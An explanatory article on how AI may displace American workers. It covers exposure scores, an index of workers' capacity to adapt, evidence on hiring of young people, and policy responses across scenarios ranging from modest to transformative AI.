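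Workers expect much worse. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 Americans between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among those who used it at work and 18 percent among those who did not. Among users in similar occupations, the estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten hours of weekly use. Earlier research shows that people who expect a layoff change their spending and job search, so some of these workers may be better prepared if one comes.

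### Jobs that employers stopped filling

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

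The figure depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at the old pace. If growth had slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected number of these jobs today would be about 32.7 million and the gap would be 0.8 million. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a gap twice as large as the institute's. He counted jobs in finance, information and business services, and attributed the gap mainly to managers who put off hiring quarter after quarter and did not replace people who left, which layoff statistics don't capture.

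Output in these industries kept growing as their workforce shrank. By early 2026 they employed 1.9 percent fewer people than at their peak in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Levanon interprets this as a rise in productivity. AI could have caused it, but so could firms shedding people they hired in the pandemic boom and no longer needed. The November report lists both that and higher interest rates as other possible causes.

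Evidence on young workers is more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the wider economy. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses linked employer and employee records to compare people aged 22 to 24 across combinations of industry and state. In the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, hiring of this age group dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their employment fell by 12 percent over the next ten quarters, mainly because of the drop in hiring, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries.

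The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it can recover without the lost jobs coming back. An employer that has 100 young workers and hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If its number of young workers falls to 88, hiring only about 18 a year keeps the rate at about 20 percent.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a similar pattern in payroll records from ADP, which show each worker's occupation. Among young workers, employment fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, while exposure made very little difference for older workers. A general slump in office work is therefore a less likely explanation, because it should have affected older workers too, unless firms respond to slumps mainly by hiring fewer beginners.

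The main dispute is about timing. Brookings summarises work by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. Exposed occupations also differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can work from home. The Census paper tested some of these explanations. Some of its estimates point to shifts that began around the start of the pandemic, and monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment. But neither interest rates nor the earlier trends explained the sudden drop in hiring.

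AI therefore probably caused some of the fall in hiring of young people, though nobody can yet say how much. Those affected may have found work in less exposed industries, which a count of jobs in exposed industries would not show. If they did not, a bad start to their careers could hold down their pay for about ten years, judging by past recessions.

### Who is exposed

Exposure scores try to identify the work that AI could change next. The most widely used come from Eloundou and co-authors (2024), who asked for which tasks a language model of the GPT-4 generation could double a worker's productivity. The version that Manning and Aguirre use is

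exposure(o) = share of tasks the model could speed up alone + ½ · share it could speed up only with extra software

If an occupation has ten tasks, and a model could speed up four of them on its own and another four with extra software, its exposure is 0.4 + ½ × 0.4, or 60 percent. Newer systems can do more than GPT-4, so the scores probably understate current exposure. Highly paid jobs that require education beyond high school tend to score highest, whereas earlier automation took over routine factory and office jobs.

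Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, a published comment on an earlier draft of Manning and Aguirre's paper, explains why high exposure need not mean fewer jobs. Suppose AI could do 40 percent of the work in each of two occupations. In the first, it does 40 percent of every task. In the second, it does four of the ten tasks completely and none of the other six. Workers in the second occupation can spend the time they save on those six tasks, and if they become productive enough, employers may want more of them. Workers in the first have no such tasks to switch to. Research on AI that Papanikolaou co-wrote found that employment fell where average exposure was higher, but fell less where exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

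Firms may also be slow to use AI for work it could do. Hartley and colleagues find that office and administrative workers use it less than their exposure scores predict. Clerks may have avoided job losses so far only because their employers do not yet use AI fully, or the scores may overstate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

### The adaptive capacity index

Exposure scores also give no indication of how well workers would cope after losing a job. Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity to estimate this. It covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9 percent of American workers, and combines four measures:

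- **Liquid savings.** This is the median worker's wealth outside the home, vehicles and business, minus debts such as credit card balances. The index uses its logarithm, so an extra $1,000 counts for more where people have little.
- **Skill transferability.** This measures how closely an occupation's skills match those that other occupations require.
- **Local job density.** This is the average number of jobs per square mile, also in logarithms, in the areas where people in the occupation work.
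- **Age.** This is the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Skill transferability is the most complicated of the four. For each pair of occupations, Manning and Aguirre compare ratings of how important various skills and activities are, using a similarity score like the one behind Ivanov's measure of changing occupations. They then average the scores over every occupation a worker might move to:

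T(i) = Σ jobs(j) · similarity(i,j) · (1 + growth(j)) / Σ jobs(j) · (1 + growth(j))

Here jobs(j) is the number of people in occupation j, and growth(j) is the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for it between 2024 and 2034. Suppose there are only two destinations. One has 2 million jobs, a similarity of 0.9 and a projected decline of 10 percent. The other has 1 million jobs, a similarity of 0.6 and projected growth of 20 percent. The transferability score is (2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 × 1.2) / (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.2), or 0.78. The projections lower the score from 0.80 because the more similar occupation is shrinking.

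The four measures come in different units, so Manning and Aguirre combine them as follows:

1. Replace extreme values, those beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles, with the values at those percentiles.
2. Express each measure as the number of standard deviations an occupation lies above or below the average, and reverse the sign for age.
3. Take the simple average of the four, so that each has equal weight.
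4. Rank the occupations by this average. An occupation's final score is the share of all workers whose occupations rank below it.

Suppose an occupation's savings are 0.8 standard deviations below average, its transferability is 0.4 below, its local density is 0.1 above and its share of older workers is 0.9 above. A higher share of older workers lowers the score, so the occupation's average is (−0.8 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.9) / 4 = −0.5. If a quarter of workers are in occupations with a lower average, it scores 0.25. The score only ranks occupations, so if every worker in the country lost half their savings, no occupation's score would change much.

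### Clerks and professionals

Workers more exposed to AI were, on average, better placed than others to adapt to job loss. Across occupations, the correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity was 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million were in occupations with capacity in the bottom quarter. According to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary of the research by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), about 86 percent of those 6.1 million are women.

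| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 0.14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 0.22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 0.23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists | 58% | 0.30 | 965,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 0.29 | 53,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 0.99 | 646,000 |
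| Marketing managers | 60% | 1.00 | 385,000 |

The first three occupations account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million. Raising the 0.25 cut-off slightly would add receptionists and interpreters and bring the total to about 7.1 million.

These workers are spread fairly evenly across the country. In nine out of ten metropolitan and smaller urban areas, they make up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of the workforce. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

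### What the index can predict

Much of the link between AI exposure and capacity to adapt comes from savings. Their correlation with exposure is 0.59, compared with 0.43 for local density and 0.23 for transferable skills. Exposed occupations also have a slightly larger share of older workers, which lowers their capacity scores. But savings mainly protect people from hardship, so a financial analyst with a high score may still earn much less for years after a layoff.

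Some evidence suggests that highly paid workers lose more when displaced. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study by Braga in which displaced Americans with a bachelor's degree took pay cuts of about 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for those who had not finished high school. In Sweden, however, Athey and colleagues found that graduates lost less. Papanikolaou reports that, in the patent research he wrote with Kogan and others, when a technology made workers more productive, much of the loss to older and better-paid workers came from people who left their employer and then earned far less. Such workers may have skills that are valuable only in their present occupation, even if they have substantial savings.

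The index weights its four measures equally for simplicity, and no evidence shows that they matter equally. Papanikolaou argues that the weights should reflect how much each trait protects displaced workers. Manning and Aguirre suggest that a causal forest like the Swedish one could be used to estimate those weights. In Sweden, schooling and routine work were among the traits that best separated large losses from small ones, but the index includes neither directly. Manning and Aguirre report that the positive correlation and the concentration of vulnerable workers in clerical jobs remain when the index is built in other ways, although the scores of individual occupations are less stable.

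Papanikolaou also objects that the measure leaves out housing, the main form of saving for many households. The omission seems reasonable for measuring who can afford a long job search, since unemployed homeowners often cannot borrow against their homes. His point about age is harder to answer. Young workers may find new work more easily, but most of their wealth is future earnings, so a lasting pay cut costs them a larger share of it.

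An occupation's average can also describe individual workers poorly. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects who get the same high score. One is 30, has worked in several industries and lives in San Francisco. The other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller market. Some of the averages are also uncertain, because an occupation needed only 15 survey respondents to be included, and the researchers estimated skill ratings for about 15 percent of occupations from similar ones.

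Manning and Aguirre had no records of how workers displaced by AI fared, so they could not check the scores against outcomes. The Bureau's survey allows a rough comparison for people who lost jobs for any reason. It supports using age in the scores, since 57 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had found jobs by January 2026, compared with 73 percent of those aged 25 to 54. It does not show clerical workers doing worse, since about 69 percent of people displaced from sales and office jobs had found jobs, compared with 65 percent of those from management and professional jobs, and that difference is small enough to be chance.

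That comparison is not a fair test of the index, because it combines clerks with sales staff and leaves out what people earned in their new jobs. Most of these people also lost their jobs while other offices were still hiring clerks. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index is also based on evidence from local job losses, and that it may be less informative if AI affects many related occupations at once.

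## Which findings carry over to AI and which do not

Displaced workers have usually recovered by finding an employer, an occupation or a town that the shock had not affected. AI may leave fewer of these. The occupations it affects most directly are in management, the professions, sales and offices, and they employ 62 percent of American workers, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. A predictor of recovery should carry over to AI if it works regardless of what happens to other jobs, but it may fail if it works by leading people to unaffected jobs.

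### Findings that should hold

People with more liquid savings should still face less hardship if AI displaces them, because savings can cover rent whatever the cause of the job loss. But the money has to last longer if searches get longer. A worker with $9,000 who is $1,500 a month short can search for six months. Korinek and colleagues told 10,980 American adults that finding a job normally takes about three months, and asked how long someone displaced by AI in 2030 would take to find one in a new occupation. The median answer was about eight months. That is only what the public expects, but if it is right, this worker would run out of money two months before finding a job.

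Savings also give workers time to wait for a better offer, but waiting helps only if a better offer comes. The evidence that cash led to better pay was weak even when other employers were hiring. If AI keeps lowering pay in an occupation, a worker who holds out for their old salary may end up accepting less than their first offer.

Weak hiring should deepen losses whatever its cause. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a displaced white-collar worker's chance of finding a job in a given month is

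chance = h(white-collar) + μ · h(other)

where h is the monthly hiring rate per job seeker in each group of occupations, and μ measures how effective a search outside one's own group is compared with a search inside it. Between 2010 and 2019, about one in seven Americans who found a job crossed from one group to the other, which implies a μ of 0.17. If both hiring rates are 20 percent, the chance is 0.20 + 0.17 × 0.20, or 23.4 percent, and the average search takes a little over four months.

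If AI halved white-collar hiring and μ dropped to 0.04, the value in the researchers' most extreme scenario, the chance would fall to 10.8 percent and the average search would take more than nine months. Doubling the hiring rate in other occupations would raise the chance only to 11.6 percent, so a boom in construction or home care would do little for laid-off office workers who can't easily get those jobs. The researchers lower μ partly because many people would be searching at once for jobs that other employers had not yet created. The lower values are assumptions, since AI has not yet displaced enough people to measure them.

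Older displaced workers should also continue to fare worse, because they have fewer years to recover the cost of training and are less likely to move. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) found a similar age gap among American men as computers spread. From 1980 to 2000, pay in occupations that relied heavily on information and communications technology rose quickly relative to others, but their share of jobs grew only after 2000, and all the growth came from younger workers. Older men did not move into these occupations despite the better pay.

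After 1900, by contrast, older and younger men moved into the expanding manufacturing occupations at similar rates. Adão and colleagues attribute the difference partly to skills, because the new factory work was closer to what most men already did than computer-intensive work was in 1980. Age might therefore matter less if AI made unfamiliar work easier to learn, but older workers would still have less time to benefit.

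The loss of firm wage premiums should carry over to AI too. Someone laid off by one of the best-paying employers will probably move to one that pays less, whatever caused the layoff.

### Findings that need jobs elsewhere

Former coworkers and neighbours helped displaced workers most when their own employers were hiring. Many of an office clerk's former coworkers also work in offices, so if offices all stop hiring at once, even a clerk with many contacts will hear of few vacancies. Contacts in work less exposed to AI may become more valuable. In the past, displaced German men got more help from former coworkers who had changed industry.

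Moving helps only if some places are still hiring. A furniture worker could look for a town without furniture factories, but a secretary has no obvious place to go. The clerical workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider most vulnerable make up 2.9 percent of the workforce in San Jose and 3.1 percent in Seattle, against an average of 3.9 percent across American urban areas. Those smaller shares don't necessarily mean more openings for clerks. A displaced secretary might have to change occupation anywhere, and moving would help only if the new occupation was hiring more elsewhere.

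Schooling and big cities protected people when factory work disappeared, because city employers were adding jobs for graduates. AI exposure is highest among educated city workers, so many of the jobs that once replaced factory work are now exposed. Schooling may still help if it reflects an ability to learn new work, but a degree also keeps people in the exposed occupations. Among unemployed managers and professionals who find work, only 10 percent take a job outside white-collar occupations, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers.

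How educated workers fare will also depend on which of their tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations that computers changed over the past forty years. Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work required more expertise, so fewer people qualified for it, and employment fell 32 percent while wages rose 39 percent. In warehouses, scanners and software took over the harder part of inventory clerks' work, tracking and pricing stock. More people could then do the job, so employment rose 175 percent and wages fell 13 percent.

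Presumably, a laid-off accounting clerk would face stiffer requirements for returning to the occupation, while a laid-off inventory clerk would find openings more easily but at lower pay. Exposure scores cannot distinguish these cases, since both occupations would have scored high on exposure to computers.

Transferable skills help only if similar occupations are still hiring. Manning and Aguirre's measure cannot show whether they are, because it averages an occupation's similarity to other occupations, weighted by how many jobs each is projected to have. If AI halved the projected number of jobs in every occupation, the relative weights would not change, so every score would stay the same.

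Retraining makes up for the wages lost during the course only if the new occupation lasts long enough afterwards. The pace of AI progress makes that hard to judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that pace it would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year course. The trend may slow, and employers do not immediately use AI for everything it can do, but a student choosing a course today has little idea which tasks will still need people.

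Even an occupation with low exposure to AI could become crowded with displaced workers. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerks moving into child care and changing the prospects of the people already working there. Shorter courses would reduce the risk of training for a job that disappears. Autor and Thompson suggest using AI to build simulators, like those pilots train on, so that people can learn by practising. They expect simulators to be most useful for skills that AI can teach but not perform.

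### Re-ranking two occupations

Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity index gives higher scores to occupations whose workers live in dense labour markets and have transferable skills. An example with invented scores shows how much a ranking can depend on those two assumptions. Analysts work mostly in big cities and have skills common to many other office jobs, while inspectors work mostly in smaller places and have more specialised skills. Each score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average occupation, and a positive score for age means a younger workforce.

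| Component | Analysts, original | Inspectors, original | Analysts, revised | Inspectors, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid savings | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Skill transferability | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Local job density | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Age | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

In the original version, the analysts' average is (0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7, far above the inspectors'. The revised version ranks the inspectors higher. It reverses the sign on density, on the assumption that AI cuts the most jobs in big cities, and lowers the analysts' transferability because AI can do much of the work in the occupations they would move to. The inspectors' transferability stays the same because their alternatives involve more physical work.

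Neither change reverses the ranking by itself. Analysts still lead 0.2 to 0.1 if only density is reversed, and 0.4 to −0.2 if only transferability is cut. Reversing density is a strong assumption, because big cities have hospitals, building sites and restaurants as well as offices. If density stopped mattering and scored zero for both groups, analysts would still lead 0.15 to −0.05, so the ranking changes only if living in a big city becomes a disadvantage.

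### If AI spreads slowly and does only part of the work

How many of these findings carry over to AI depends on how fast it spreads and how much work it leaves to people. Korinek and colleagues modelled three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's white-collar work by then. None of the scenarios includes rapid progress in robotics, so even the most extreme one leaves physical work to people.

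| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| White-collar unemployment rate | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| White-collar pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

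The model probably understates what displaced workers would lose. Workers who switch to the other group of occupations earn its full wage immediately, so the model leaves out the lasting losses that follow real layoffs. It also leaves out the harm to other businesses when people without jobs spend less.

A Carnegie Endowment paper sorts views on AI and jobs into three camps. One camp, the "patient", expects AI to replace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or more. Autor and Thompson are close to this view for the next few years. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. If change is this gradual, employers could make many job cuts by not replacing people who leave, and most findings from past shocks should hold for the workers they do lay off.

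But slow change can also mean that workers are stuck. Adão and colleagues argue that computer-intensive occupations expanded slowly because older workers could not easily move into them and employers had to wait for a new generation. They estimate that people already alive when the transition began could expect to see only about half of it. Gradual progress in the technology can also lead to sudden layoffs. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Workers would then lose their jobs when few employers were hiring.

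This case favours better versions of existing programmes, such as sector-based training. Autor and Thompson also propose adding wage insurance to the ordinary American unemployment system, so that it covers anyone who loses a job involuntarily and takes a lower-paid one. They point to apprenticeships and medical residencies as models for giving experience to young people who find no openings.

### If AI spreads fast but still leaves much work to people

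Fast change creates a queue for retraining even if plenty of other work exists. If 50,000 displaced workers need retraining and colleges can take 10,000 a year, everyone gets a place immediately when the layoffs are spread evenly over five years. If all the layoffs come in one year, 40,000 people have to wait, and some give up. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this problem and finds that faster adoption displaces no more workers in total but drives more of them out of the labour force permanently.

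Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that governments should slow automation while workers are changing occupations, and then stop intervening. Automation costs money immediately, but much of the gain arrives later, as displaced workers find new work. For example, a project that costs $100 now and returns $110 in a year looks worthwhile to shareholders who discount at 5 percent, because the $110 is worth about $105 to them now. But a displaced worker who cannot borrow may value $1 today as much as $1.30 next year, so the $110 is worth only about $85 to that worker.

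In the model, firms automate too quickly, even by the standards of a government that does not care about inequality, because they consider only how their shareholders value the money. In the 2022 version, slowing automation was worth about as much to people as a 4 percent rise in their consumption. Giving $10,000 to each worker whose job was automated achieved less, because it did little for people whose money problems lasted for years. The abstract of the published version mentions "meaningful welfare gains" but gives no figure.

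The best objection to slowing automation is that a government would need to know which automation to slow. Beraja and Zorzi's model covers only technology that displaces labour, while much AI also makes workers more productive. The tax on automation they propose would delay useful tools as well if the government could not tell the two apart. Slowing automation also lowers total output, and the gains from slowing it are much smaller when people have more savings. Countries that could get enough money to displaced workers would therefore have less reason to slow automation.

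There is also little sign so far of the layoffs this case predicts. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's effects on the wider American labour market have been muted while its use has grown quickly. They think this fits both their modest scenario and the early stages of a much more extreme one.

China has begun to manage the pace directly. On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines with 18 tasks, including monitoring AI's risks to employment and giving more support to people who change jobs, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Zhang and Fan (2026) report in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* that officials are to assess the risk to jobs before they approve high-impact AI projects, and that the guidelines urge companies to give affected workers advance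 notice.

Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the government also wants AI to go first to sectors with labour shortages or dangerous work, and wants to manage the scope, pace and intensity of its use in labour-intensive industries. This resembles Beraja and Zorzi's proposal, with official approval instead of a tax, and it is similarly hard to decide which projects would do the most harm. It is too early to know whether the guidelines will change what employers do. Advance notice could help workers by letting them look for a new job while still being paid.

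American proposals concentrate on helping people after a layoff. The bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026 would raise minimum unemployment benefits and pay people while they retrain. AI Frontiers calls for larger programmes of job-search help and training. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues for helping workers now despite uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses. Income support is the safer choice if hiring collapses, because job-search help may then mostly help some applicants get jobs that others would have got.

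### If AI can do most paid work

If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, displaced workers might be unable to recover by finding new jobs. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects AI with general human abilities to raise productivity enormously while reducing the role of labour. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the growth of capital (machines, buildings and computers). Wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. They collapse if AI can do everything, and may fall earlier if automation gets far ahead of investment.

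Restrepo (2025) describes how wages might converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, once computers can do all economically valuable work. If replacing an hour of bookkeeping took $3 of computing, employers would have no reason to pay a bookkeeper much more than $3 an hour. Some work might still be left to people alone, but labour's share of national income would approach zero.

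The usual measure of recovery would then be misleading. Suppose a displaced worker's earnings fall from $50,000 to $9,000, while those of a matched worker who kept the job fall from $50,000 to $10,000. The gap is only $1,000, or 2 percent of former earnings, so an event study would show that the displaced worker had almost recovered. Income would come mainly from capital, so wealth would matter more than age, contacts or skills. Liquid savings would delay hardship but could not replace decades of wages.

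Autor and Thompson take this possibility seriously but also make the main argument against it, which is that people are bad at foreseeing new kinds of work. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find that new work also creates new expertise, for which employers pay more. But if an AI could learn new tasks as quickly as people, it might do the new work too. In chess, teams of humans and computers were briefly stronger than computers alone, until the computers improved and human help no longer made them stronger.

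New work may also come too late for displaced workers. Autor and Thompson observe that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose expertise has lost its value, and that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became programmers.

For this case they favour "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a substantial share in productive assets from birth. They prefer it to a universal basic income because owners would receive returns from their own property rather than depend on continuing political support for payments. They acknowledge that if only recent and future generations received the shares, ownership would take several decades to spread. A clerk who lost a job at 45 would need cash payments in the meantime, or a scheme that also gave shares to adults.
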